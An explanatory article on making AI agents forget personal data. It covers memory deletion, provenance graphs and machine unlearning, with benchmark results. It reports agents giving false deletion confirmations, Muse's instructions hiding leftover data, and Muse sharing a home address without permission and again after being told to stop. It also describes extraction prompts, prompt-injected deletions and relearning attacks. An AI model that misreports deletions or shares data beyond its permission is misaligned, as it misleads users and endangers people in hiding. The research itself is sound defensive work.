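This is partly because the test is strict. Each request comes with about 15 questions on average, so a system that got each one right 90% of the time would pass only about a fifth of the requests if its mistakes were independent. A system also gets credit for resisting an attack only if the same attack worked on the control version, so a model that always refuses such prompts gets none. But the systems would have failed a gentler test too, since none of them forgot more than 53.6% of the facts even when the questions were direct.

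With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0 mostly kept the facts it was asked to forget, and its wrong answers usually repeated them word for word. LangMem, using the same model, forgot over four times as many of these facts but kept only 20.0% of the unrelated ones. It deleted information that no request had mentioned, including a user's street address.

Over-deletion explains only part of LangMem's losses. In the control version, where nobody asked it to forget anything, it could recall only 50.4% of the facts in question. If it stored the unrelated facts equally badly, about half of them were missing from the start, and over-deletion accounts for another 30 percentage points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it stored far more and deleted more selectively, so the language model that runs a memory seems to matter as much as the memory's design.

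The model with the whole transcript had no memory to delete from, and it tended to refuse too much. On DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it gave 81 wrong answers about unrelated facts, and in 66 of them it claimed not to have the information. It was also weakest against prompts that told it to disregard earlier deletion requests, because those requests were all that kept it from revealing the information.

Systems appeared to do much better when asked to replace an old value with a new one. With the two stronger language models, every system succeeded on at least 61.9% of these requests. But the test checks only whether the system gives the new value. If a user who now prefers Italian food asks which restaurants she likes, a system can answer correctly by storing "Italian" next to "Thai" and using the newer entry. The old value then stays in memory word for word, and no system resisted more than 30.5%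 of the attempts to extract old values. This is a serious problem for someone who has moved to escape a former partner, though it hardly matters to someone whose tastes have changed.

GPT-5.6-Luna wrote all the conversations, which are about fictional people, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash graded the answers. A human checker agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts, so the grading is probably sound. A more serious limit is that the agents in BEMULA only talk. Agents with tools also leave facts in caches, logs and outside services, so they would probably do worse. The benchmark also doesn't cover delete buttons, which let a user remove an entry without relying on the model to understand her, although she still has to find the copies.

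### Tracing what came from the target

A search for the address finds entries that resemble it, but a reply can reveal a fact without resembling it. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows this with Gemini. A user says they live in Paris, then asks about a nearby river, swimming and museums. The user deletes the messages that mention Paris, but Gemini's warning about swimming in the Seine and its list of museums stay in the chat. When the user asks for a paragraph for a job application, Gemini writes that their preferred location is Paris.

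Ohrimenko's solution is to record which earlier messages the model had in its context whenever it wrote a reply. If a message was in the context, the reply may contain something from it, and so may any later reply that had this reply in its context. The set of messages that depend on a message m is therefore recursive:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ whose context contained m

A correct deletion removes everything in Dep(m) and nothing else.

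In her example, the user's messages are odd-numbered and the model's replies are even-numbered. Message 1 is "I live in Paris" and reply 2 acknowledges it. Reply 4 had messages 1 and 3 in its context, reply 6 had only message 5, and reply 8 had messages 1 and 7. A provenance graph shows where each reply came from, with an arrow from each message to every reply that used it. Here, arrows lead from message 1 to replies 2, 4 and 8, and no arrows lead from those replies. Deleting message 1 therefore also removes 2, 4 and 8, while 3, 5, 6 and 7 stay.

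Ohrimenko built this into a system called DeLLM, which sits between the user and a language model that has no memory of its own. For each new message, DeLLM searches the stored conversation and gives the model at most five earlier messages that exceed a minimum similarity. It then saves the reply and its arrows. When the user asks to delete something, DeLLM finds the matching messages, follows the arrows and removes everything it reaches. Keeping the contexts small limits how much a later deletion removes.

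She tested DeLLM on two sets of invented facts. In the first, the model received 440 facts about 22 fictitious authors, and the user asked it to delete the 40 facts about two of them. In the second, each of 100 invented people told the model ten facts about themselves and asked it to delete one. The table shows the percentage of questions about the deleted facts that the model answered correctly before and after the request, and a lower percentage afterwards is better.

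| Language model | System | Authors, before | Authors, after | Personal facts, before | Personal facts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | No memory | 32.5 | 32.5 | 1 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | Ordinary memory | 75 | 70 | 100 | 96 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | DeLLM | 95 | 27.5 | 100 | 2.5 |
| gpt-5-nano | No memory | 35 | 35 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| gpt-5-nano | Ordinary memory | 89 | 95 | 100 | 98.5 |
| gpt-5-nano | DeLLM | 92.5 | 37.5 | 100 | 2.5 |

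After deletion, DeLLM scored at most 2.5 points higher than a model with no memory, which can only guess. The ordinary memory's score barely changed. With gpt-5-nano, it answered more questions about the deleted authors correctly after deletion than before, perhaps because each deletion request repeated the fact to be deleted and so placed it closer to the question.

Answers about the facts that the user wanted to keep did not get worse. Answers about the authors improved from 83.5% to 89.3% with gpt-4.1-nano and from 76.3% to 85.3% with gpt-5-nano, and answers about the personal facts stayed at or near 100%. However, giving the model only a few messages lowered accuracy on 100 conversations written by people. DeLLM answered 79% and 69% of those questions correctly with the two models, compared with 84% and 76% when the model read everything.

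For 20 of the invented people, Ohrimenko also tried deleting by similarity alone, without the graph. With a fairly low similarity threshold, the model still answered 9% of the questions about deleted facts, and its score on the facts it should have kept fell from 100% to 86%. When Ohrimenko lowered the threshold until the deletion was as thorough as DeLLM's, that score fell to 25.8%. The right threshold differed between datasets.

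DeLLM had an easier task than the systems in BEMULA, because each request specified exactly which message to delete. The graph also doesn't connect the user's own messages to each other. If she mentions in May that she always runs beside the Seine, no arrow leads from "I live in Paris" to that message. The system has to search for it, which can introduce errors. Ohrimenko suggests showing the user everything the system would delete, with reasons, and asking for confirmation, as file systems do.

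### When one deletion empties the conversation

Chatbots commonly include the last exchange in every context, so that the user can write "make it shorter" without explaining what "it" is. Under Ohrimenko's definition, each reply then depends on every earlier message. Reply 4 has reply 2 in its context, and reply 6 has reply 4, so deleting message 1 removes every later reply, even those on unrelated topics. A running summary has the same effect if the system adds it to each context, because the summary depends on every message it covers.

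DeLLM avoids the chain by including the last exchange only when the search finds it relevant. A follow-up such as "make it shorter" gives the search very little to match, so DeLLM would probably handle some ordinary conversations worse.

Leaving out the last exchange is not always enough. Suppose each message enters the contexts of r later replies on average. Deleting one message then removes about r replies directly, r² replies that used those, and so on:

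r + r² + r³ + … = r/(1 − r), if r is less than 1

The true number is lower where the paths overlap. With r = 0.5 the sum is 1 reply, and with r = 0.9 it is 9. Once r reaches 1, the sum has no limit and the deletion spreads to the end of the conversation. If every context in DeLLM held its full five earlier messages, r would be 2.5, since only half the messages in a conversation are replies. The similarity threshold lowers r, and unrelated topics stop the spread. Ohrimenko's tests would not have revealed the problem because their questions covered only facts in the user's own messages. No arrow leads to a user's message, so DeLLM never deletes one as a dependent.

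Ohrimenko considers looser definitions that would delete less. A system could remove only the replies that had the message directly in their context, or it could follow the arrows for a fixed number of steps. One of her examples shows what the first option would miss. The model saw only the five most recent messages, and "I live in Paris" had dropped out by the time it wrote reply 8. But reply 8 used reply 4, which had used that message, so reply 8 still revealed the location. Following the arrows for a fixed number of steps would miss similar replies beyond the limit.

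A system could also estimate how strongly each message influenced a reply and keep the replies it barely affected. This would preserve the advice about the egg, and it fits the purpose better than counting steps. But an address is only a few words long, so a message that had little effect on a reply as a whole may still have supplied the line containing it. The system could use the estimate to choose which replies to check, then search those for the fact itself.

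The right choice depends on how much harm an error could do. For a withdrawn restaurant preference, removing the direct dependents is probably enough. For the address of someone in hiding, removing the full set is safer. Losing old replies is a small loss because the user's own messages remain and the agent can answer her again.

Even the strict definition doesn't quite meet the counterfactual standard. The imagined twin that never received "I live in Paris" would still have answered message 3, just without knowing the city, whereas DeLLM leaves a gap there. To match the twin, DeLLM would have to regenerate the missing replies from what is left.

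### Summaries that outlive their source

Ohrimenko proposes treating a summary as another derived message. If the user deletes one of its sources, the system writes a new summary from the remaining sources. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a system skips this step.

The researchers planted three canaries in each of 500 conversation histories. A canary is a made-up, distinctive piece of data whose later appearance shows that a system kept it. These canaries were codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, which a simulated user called a private session token. The researchers stored the histories either in full or as summaries of key facts, then tried to get the codes back with direct questions, indirect questions and fake developer commands.

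Summarising cut the extraction rate for the codes from 73% to 29% with Gemma 3 12B and from 70% to 28% with GPT-4o-mini, a reduction of about 60% for both. Accuracy on ordinary questions about the user fell by only about five percentage points. An earlier abstract of the study gave larger reductions of 76% and 64%, but the July 2026 version replaced those figures.

But summaries also create a second copy for a deletion to miss. To measure this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues define a Forgetting Residue Score for each tier t of the memory, such as the raw messages or the summaries:

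FRS_t = the share of canaries that an attacker can still recover from tier t after deletion

The score for the whole system is the highest of these, because an attacker needs only one tier that leaks.

When they deleted only the raw messages, the score was 21% with Gemma and 22% with GPT-4o-mini. With no deletion, the summaries had leaked 21% and 20%, so deleting the originals did not remove codes that had already reached a summary. Three other methods brought the score to zero on both models: writing new summaries from the cleaned messages, scrubbing the code from every tier, and replacing it everywhere with a redaction mark. The earlier abstract had credited only the last two.

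The figure of about 20% probably understates the risk for an address, because a summary of someone's key facts is more likely to include their address than a meaningless code. The zeros are also uncertain. The deletion test used only 50 histories, and no failures in 50 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The attacks also counted only exact copies of the code, so they would have missed a paraphrase, and they did not examine embeddings or caches.

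The three successful methods differ in what they need and what they reveal. A redaction mark is quick to insert, but "the user lives at [REDACTED]" still reveals that there was an address. A new summary leaves no such trace, but the system can write one only if it still has the other source messages. A provider that keeps summaries but deletes raw messages after 30 days therefore can't use this method on day 31. It could instead store each fact in a summary separately, with a link to its source, and delete only the fact to be forgotten.

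### Hidden entries and false confirmations

Making an entry unavailable to the model is easier than deleting it from disk. Ohrimenko's definition permits either, since a system may mark messages as unavailable for future contexts, but this is only non-use because the messages remain stored.

Even a real deletion command may leave data behind. *Your Android phone may remember AI chats you thought you deleted* (Keverenge, 2026) describes ORISA, a forensic tool from Georgia Tech that recovers deleted conversations from AI apps on Android phones. In one experiment, it recovered 26 facts that a user had shared, while the original session could still reach only 14. The tool requires forensic access to the phone's data, and its success doesn't show that anyone could do the same to a cloud chatbot. But it does show that an agent's inability to recall a fact is poor evidence that the fact is gone.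 Cloud services can also take time to delete data. *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation* (Rojas, 2026) reports, citing OpenAI's help pages, that a memory summary can remain for 30 days after the user deletes the chat it was based on.

An agent may still confirm a deletion immediately. In August 2026, Ohrimenko told ChatGPT a fact and asked it to forget it, but the fact reappeared in the next exchange. She also asked Microsoft's Copilot to forget a fact and removed that fact from the saved memories. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information, but referred to it later in the same chat because the chat history still contained it. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

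The model in these cases is not necessarily lying. It produces a sentence that fits the request, but it usually cannot see what happened in storage. The software can fix this by writing the confirmation itself, after it has deleted the data and checked the result. It could then report that it removed the address from saved memories and two summaries, and that the original message is still in the chat.

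Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analyzes internal files that users of Muse, Meta's personal agent, can open themselves. A Meta spokesperson told the magazine that people can always tell Muse to "forget" specific things. But such a request doesn't necessarily erase the message that contained the information, and Muse's instructions forbid it to mention that the original messages "may remain visible in the chat" or to describe this as something it failed to erase. Meta did not dispute the findings.

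Users can scroll up and delete a message that is still visible in the chat, but they have no reason to look for it if they believe the deletion is complete. If the user in hiding hears only that her agent has forgotten the address, she may leave the March conversation on a tablet that her former partner can unlock.

An agent can also acknowledge an instruction and then violate it. According to the Chatbots Behaving Badly blog post *Muse Said He Was Home*, the tech reviewer Matt Robb let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard and gave it his home address for the pickup. Muse accepted an offer and sent the buyer the address without asking Robb. He told it to stop sharing the address, but when he tested this with friends, Muse shared it again. Robb had asked Muse to withhold the address, not delete it, but the outcome suggests why someone in his position might prefer deletion.

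### Copies that have left the system

Muse could not have taken the address back from the buyer by deleting anything afterwards. Sending an email, order or message gives someone else a copy of the information, and an agent that collects data from another service makes its own copy. In August 2026 the product executive Claire Vo found that a personal agent called Instinct was still acting on her emails after she had revoked its access to her Google account. According to the AI Incident Database, Instinct had kept copies of the emails to search later. The last stored email seems to have predated the disconnection, so revoking access probably stopped the agent from collecting new emails, but it did not delete the copies it already had.

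Links can leave traces in places that people don't usually think of as storage. When a Muse user shared a conversation, the web address of the shared page contained a descriptive title. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains that these addresses could appear in searchable records of the domain name system, the directory that computers use to find websites. Researchers found about 6,800 such addresses. After Meta suspended the feature, 40 pages that they tested no longer opened. Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) notes that the addresses were still in the records, so a title such as "Moving out of Alder Street" would have remained there after the shared page stopped opening.

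Agents may also share what they learn with each other. According to Muse's instructions, as quoted by Time, agents on separate virtual machines "teach each other through shared lessons" after removing names and other identifying details. Meta says that it uses such lessons to improve the product and doesn't share them directly between users' machines. Either way, removing the name also removes the link needed to find the lesson after a later forget request. This does little harm if the lesson is general, such as the hour at which people answer reminders, but if it still contains a rare detail, nobody can find that detail to remove it.

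Muse also keeps notes on people its users mention, including people who have never used it. The former partner's agent may have an entry on where the user lives, and a forget request to her own agent will not delete that entry.

Goel and colleagues argue that the memory system should be responsible for deletion, partly because of problems like these. Stored information outlasts the agent that wrote it, and one user may let many agents read the same memory, including some she didn't build and can't inspect. If each agent were responsible for its own deletions, her information would be only as safe as the least careful agent made it. With a shared memory, she can send a forget request to one place. That request doesn't delete what agents have already copied into their own files, so the memory would also have to record which agents read each entry.

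A provenance graph could hold that record if it covered tools as well as messages. Ohrimenko leaves open how to represent tool calls and what it would mean to delete their results. The graph could include a node for each recipient. When the user asks the agent to forget 14 Alder Street, the system would follow the arrows to a furniture shop, a courier and a calendar shared with her sister. It could delete the calendar entry if it still has permission, and ask the two companies to delete the address. Article 19 of the GDPR already requires a company that erases personal data to inform everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

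The graph should also limit who can start such a chain. If an agent can call a delete tool, an attacker could use a malicious web page to trick it into deleting a memory, and the deletion would spread to every derived copy and every partner company. Ohrimenko suggests checking that the request comes from a trusted source and confirming it with the user.

Some recipients will refuse to delete the address or never answer. The agent should then give the user a list of them, such as the courier on 3 March and the shop on the same day, without repeating the address. She may need this list more than she needs the deletion, because anyone on it could still reveal where she lives.

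## Removing information from a model's weights

If the provider trained a model on the March conversation, the weights may contain a trace of 14 Alder Street, and that trace would not appear on any list of recipients. The provider may have updated the model itself or trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts a frozen model. The model could also have learned the address from a web page in its original training data, before the user first used the agent.

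Deleting the saved memory does not change the weights, and machine unlearning does not clear the memory store.

### Cleaning the memory and the weights together

*Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the copy in the model's weights and the copy in the agent's memory can each restore the other, a process it calls backflow. A model that still knows the address may mention it in a reply, and the agent then saves the reply as a new memory. An entry left in memory can also enter the weights when the provider next trains on the agent's transcripts.

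Their system first cleans the memory by blocking the deleted entries from search, following the links to derived copies and removing the copies that no other memory supports. A summary that also draws on other memories may survive, perhaps with the address still in it. The system then trains the weights, pushing the model's word probabilities towards those of a randomly initialised network on questions it should forget. It rewards the correct answer as usual on the other questions.

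Wang and colleagues tried this on a medical model with a memory, which had to forget 100 exam questions. The last column gives the chance that an attacker who sees the model's loss on two questions can tell which one the model trained on, so 0.5 is ideal.

| What the system cleaned | Correct on questions to forget | Correct on unseen questions | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
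| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Cleaning both worked best, although most of the change came from cleaning the weights. But the original model did no better on the questions it was supposed to forget than on unseen ones. A model that had never trained on them would probably score around 90% too, so 73% is too low by the counterfactual standard. Exam questions are also a poor stand-in for an address, because a model can answer them from general medical knowledge.

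Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, tested whether information removed from a model's weights stays forgotten when the model runs as an agent. They used TOFU, a standard set of 4,000 questions about 200 fictional authors, and tried to make two models trained on all 200 forget ten of them. They scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. On Qwen3-8B, the method that seemed to remove the most information cut the score for the ten authors from 43.6% to 16.8%. When the same model ran as an agent with a memory and a search tool, the score rose to 36.9%, the highest of the three methods they compared.

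It is unclear how the answers came back. The paper's main text says that the memory restored them, but a note beside one of its figures says that the memory held no record of the ten authors. Notes about other authors may have helped the model produce plausible answers, or the knowledge may never have left the weights. The 16.8% was misleading in any case, because the method also cut the score for authors the model should have kept, from 43.4% to 19.1%. The unlearned models also tended to make up answers instead of declining, which is a risk with an agent that fills in order forms.

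### Retraining on shards

Exact unlearning is any method that produces a model indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted record. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu et al., 2025) describes the best-known shortcut, SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated"). A provider splits the training data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines the models, for example by letting them vote on each answer. Since each record influences only one model, the provider can delete a record by retraining only that model.

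With 20 equal shards, one deleted record means repeating about one twentieth of the training. If the full training costs 100,000 euros, the deletion costs about 5,000. The saving shrinks when the provider handles many requests at once. If m records lie in random shards, the expected share of the training to repeat is

1 − (19/20)^m

or 40% for ten records and 95% for sixty. Slicing reduces the cost somewhat. The provider feeds each shard to its model in slices and saves a copy of the model before each new slice, so it can restart from the last copy that predates the record.

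This scheme suits large language models poorly. Their abilities depend on training a single model on an enormous amount of text, so twenty models that each saw a twentieth of it would be much weaker. Running all twenty for every reply would also be expensive. In addition, the same fact is often in several records. If the address appears in an order, a complaint and three web pages, it may be in five shards, and the provider has to find every copy.

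Adapters make the idea practical for what an agent learns from its own user. The large model stays frozen, and the provider trains a separate adapter for each person. A common design stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A full update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while two thin matrices of width 8 have 65,536 in total, or 0.4% as many. If the user leaves, the provider deletes her adapter and with it everything the weights had learned from her. If she only wants the address removed, a provider that keeps one adapter per month can retrain the March adapter without the conversation about the desk.

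This is exact only while the adapters stay separate. If April's adapter started from March's, or was trained on replies that the agent wrote using March's, the provider has to retrain April's too. Merging many users' adapters into one shared model brings back the original problem. Deleting an adapter also can't remove an address that the frozen model learned from the web.

### Raising the loss on the forget set

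When retraining is too expensive, a provider can use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the finished model until it resembles a retrained one. The provider needs a forget set D_f, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set D_r, with examples of what it should keep. Ordinary training lowers a loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. Gradient difference, one of the methods that Lin and colleagues tested, reverses the sign for the forget set:

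minimise −L(D_f) + L(D_r)

The minus sign makes this objective unstable. As the probability p of the address approaches zero, the loss −ln(p) grows without limit, so the objective can always improve. Cutting p from 50% to 1% improves it by ln(50), or about 3.9. Cutting p from 1% to 0.02% improves it by another 3.9, although the model already almost never produced the address. Training therefore keeps changing the weights to lower p, and because the same weights also produce other text, the model may end up writing nonsense. The retain set counters this only for the kinds of text it contains.

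Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang, Lin, Bai and Mei introduced in 2024, puts a floor under the objective. It compares the current model's probability for the unwanted answer y to a question x, π_θ(y|x), with the probability that a frozen copy from before the unlearning gives it, π_ref(y|x). If r is the ratio π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the loss is

L_NPO = (2/β) · (average over D_f of ln(1 + r^β))

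where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. This loss can't fall below zero. Compared with simply raising the ordinary loss, NPO pushes on each example with strength

w = 2r^β/(1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and the two methods push equally hard. With β = 1, w is about 0.02 once the model is 100 times less likely to give the address, so the pushing has almost stopped. A smaller β delays this, and the floor disappears as β approaches zero.

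NPO can still damage the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the score for the ten authors from 49.8% to 27.0%, while gradient difference cut it only to 43.5%. But NPO also lowered the score for the other authors from 50.2% to 34.4%, while gradient difference lowered it only to 48.7%.

### Removed or only hidden

A model that no longer gives the address may still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by what the weights could reveal. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

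I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the user had lived at number 41 instead of 14, the unlearned weights would not differ in any predictable way.

Nobody can calculate how much information about unlearned facts remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with a relearning attack, which tries to restore forgotten knowledge by training the model a little further. They collected facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of various 20th-century events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Since the 628 facts contain no clues to the 157, any knowledge of the 157 that returned must have been in the weights all along.

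All three unlearning methods in the study mostly hid facts from the models' original training instead of removing them. After a fine-tuning attack, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy on these facts that the original model had after the same fine-tuning. The methods were run at settings that lowered accuracy on other knowledge by at most 5%.

Information an agent learns later may be easier to remove. Deeb and Roger also fine-tuned a model on the birth years of invented people and then made it unlearn them. With two of the three unlearning methods, the attack restored less than 35% of the original accuracy. It may have recovered almost none of the unlearned information, because a model that had never learned the birth years still got up to 31.2% right after the same attack. But the test used a single artificial dataset, and with the third method the attack recovered most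 of the facts.

*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports less encouraging results for fine-tuned facts. After gradient ascent or NPO, models quickly recovered facts about invented authors when trained on those facts again, while a model retrained without them was the most resistant. Training on the facts again also teaches them, so some recovery is weak evidence that the models had retained them. But a model that had lost the facts should not learn them faster than one that never had them.

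Fine-tuning a model on the user's own address poses little threat to her, because the attacker must already have the address. Deeb and Roger's attack does threaten her, because her former partner could fine-tune the model on the addresses of people he knows and recover hers. He would need the weights or access to a fine-tuning service. The provider might even restore the address by accident. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning on other material brought back forgotten facts, in one case using questions of the same form about different authors.

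Newer methods resist relearning better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) finds that unlearning mainly alters the dominant components of a model's internal representations, which fine-tuning easily reverses, and proposes altering the minor ones instead. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), NPO's forgetting score on hazardous biology fell from 0.74 to 0.49 after three passes of relearning, while a hardened version stayed at 0.74. With 60 examples to relearn from, the hardened version dropped to 0.64 and plain NPO to 0.37. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), a variant of NPO stayed close to a model never trained on the data, though the attack used only a tenth of the forgotten material.

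A high forgetting score before an attack does not reliably show whether the forgetting will last afterwards. *BLADE* (2026) reports a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 on one TOFU test but did worse after its developers trained the model on the forget set again. *Not All Change Is Damage* found that a model that resists relearning may also become substantially worse at learning new tasks, which would be a drawback for an agent meant to adapt to its user.

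### Distilling a fresh model

A model that behaves as if it never learned something may still retain the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialised model trained to imitate the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

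They turned this into a method. The developer first applies ordinary unlearning and then trains a fresh model to copy the unlearned model's outputs, which is known as distillation. The fresh model acquires the behaviour without the old weights, where the knowledge was hidden. To save computing power, the developer can damage the old weights instead of discarding them:

θ_start = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + α·s·N

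where N is random noise, s is its scale, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model disappears before distillation repairs the rest. A higher α gives more resistance and takes more computing. At the strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing.

Those figures come from small models on artificial tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, the method also made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained it too briefly, since the distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

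No provider will spend 60% of the cost of a new model to remove one address. But companies already distil large models into cheaper ones, so they could collect deletion requests and apply them all before the next distillation. The user would have to wait for the new model, and the provider would have to retire the old one.

### Filtering data before training

The strongest results come from leaving the data out of training in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. The models did not get worse at unrelated tasks. They also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, whereas earlier safeguards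 usually failed within a few hundred steps. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads.)

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. The largest model trained on token-filtered data, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering were more effective on larger models.

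In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with unlearning during training. They removed medical documents from the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. The table shows how much medical text an attacker needed to make a model of about one billion parameters perform as well on such text as the unfiltered model.

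| Protection | Tokens of medical text needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with unlearning during training | 2.09 million |

Undoing the combined method took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering alone, up from three times with the smallest model. The combined method also did somewhat more harm to answers about biology, the closest subject the model was supposed to keep. And 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the original training text, so a determined attacker could still undo the protection. That figure is not directly comparable to the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicts medical text.

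These experiments removed whole subjects. A personal agent's provider could similarly remove the address from the transcripts before any training run, as a write filter does when it replaces an address with a placeholder. This should be easier than removing medicine, because a program can search for known addresses. But the provider has to know before training that the information is private. If it trained on the March conversation in April, the user's request in June comes too late for a filter.

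Filtering also doesn't stop an agent from using information it reads later. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer into the context window, their filtered models answered questions about the missing biology well. An agent with a memory and a search tool constantly brings such text into its context. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of a subject, prevented these answers, but it failed when the researchers both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model.

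### Facts the model can still infer

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) object in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removing data from a model does not stop it from producing the same information, because the model may infer that information from what remains. The objection is strongest for broad subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes evidence that language models can piece together general knowledge from fragments scattered through their training data, but says it is still an open question whether harmless data alone can teach a model something dangerous.

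The objection is weaker for arbitrary facts. Deeb and Roger apply their definition only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, and a house number is one of these. A model can't work out 14 Alder Street from general knowledge about cities. If it can work out the street from the user's tram stop and the school opposite her window, the training data revealed her street in more than one place, and the provider has to remove those details as well.

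Even an unlearned model that meets the counterfactual standard can still reveal, by inference, where someone in hiding lives. A filter on the agent's replies could stop it from naming the street, but a filter alone would leave the address in the weights, where anyone able to fine-tune the model might recover it. To protect the person, the provider needs to remove the address from the weights and also block replies that reveal it by inference.

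## Training an agent to forget

Filters, timers and unlearning all act on an agent from outside. A provider could instead try to change the agent's own tendencies, so that it declines to store a bank code, or deletes an address that has become dangerous, without a specific rule for either case. The easiest way to try this is to tell the model to forget, which requires no training.

### Telling a model to forget

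*Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests in-context forgetting on about 2,000 conversations. It defines this as setting aside interfering information while still using the rest of the context, with no change to the weights. If the user gives 14 Alder Street as their address, then says to forget it and gives a new one, the model should put the new address on the next order form. Models struggled when the conversation contained interfering information but did well otherwise. Being better at remembering did not make a model better at forgetting, so providers can't expect forgetting to improve as memory does. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) calls the underlying problem proactive interference, a psychology term for old information getting in the way of new.

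Even an agent that forgets perfectly in context only stops using the information, because the text stays in the context window. An instruction about what to store would do more for privacy, but models follow those poorly too. In *AdaMem* (2026), an agent keeps a written policy on which facts to store and revises it after feedback. Accuracy on later questions rose from 80.0% with Mem0 to 84.35%, and the memory shrank by about 9%. But even with a policy improved by explicit feedback, the model rejected only about a fifth of the distractors that the researchers had planted.

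Models are no more reliable at withholding stored facts. *CIMemories* (2025) gives models synthetic user profiles with over 100 attributes each, and tasks in which some of those attributes should not be disclosed. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. It reached 25.1% when the same prompts were run five times, because the model leaked different attributes on each run.

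### Rewarding correct answers

Most attempts to train better memory habits use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two models this way in *Memory-R1*. A memory manager compares each new piece of information with related entries and chooses ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NOOP, which leaves the memory unchanged. A second model answers questions using the entries that a search returns. To train the manager, the researchers applied the operation it chose, had the second model answer a question, and gave the manager a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matched the reference and 0 if it didn't, so nobody had to label which operation was correct.

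The questions come from LoCoMo, a set of conversations of about 600 turns each. Yan and colleagues used 152 questions for training, 81 for validation and 1,307 for testing. They compared two training algorithms. PPO uses a second network to estimate how good each situation is, and GRPO compares several attempts at the same decision. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage under GRPO is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

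Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and penalizes drifting too far from the original model. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The first score measures word overlap with the correct answer, and a language model judge assigns the second.

| Memory system | Word overlap | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, no training | 30.4 | 45.7 |
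| Imitating GPT-5's choices | 42.8 | 58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, PPO | 41.1 | 57.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, GRPO | 45.0 | 62.7 |

GRPO scored almost 50% higher than Mem0 on word overlap, but only a few points higher than plain imitation, and PPO did slightly worse than imitation. Much of the gain came from training the answering model. With an untrained model in that role, the judge's score was 47.8.

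The reward trains the manager to delete entries that would lead to wrong answers, such as an old delivery date, but not to delete useful secrets. Suppose the user mentions a door code and a later question asks for it. Of four attempts, three store the code and receive a reward of 1, and one drops it and receives 0. The advantage is 0.58 for each attempt that stored the code and −1.73 for the one that dropped it, so training pushes the manager towards keeping the code. If no later question depends on the code, all four attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero, and these attempts don't change the manager's behaviour.

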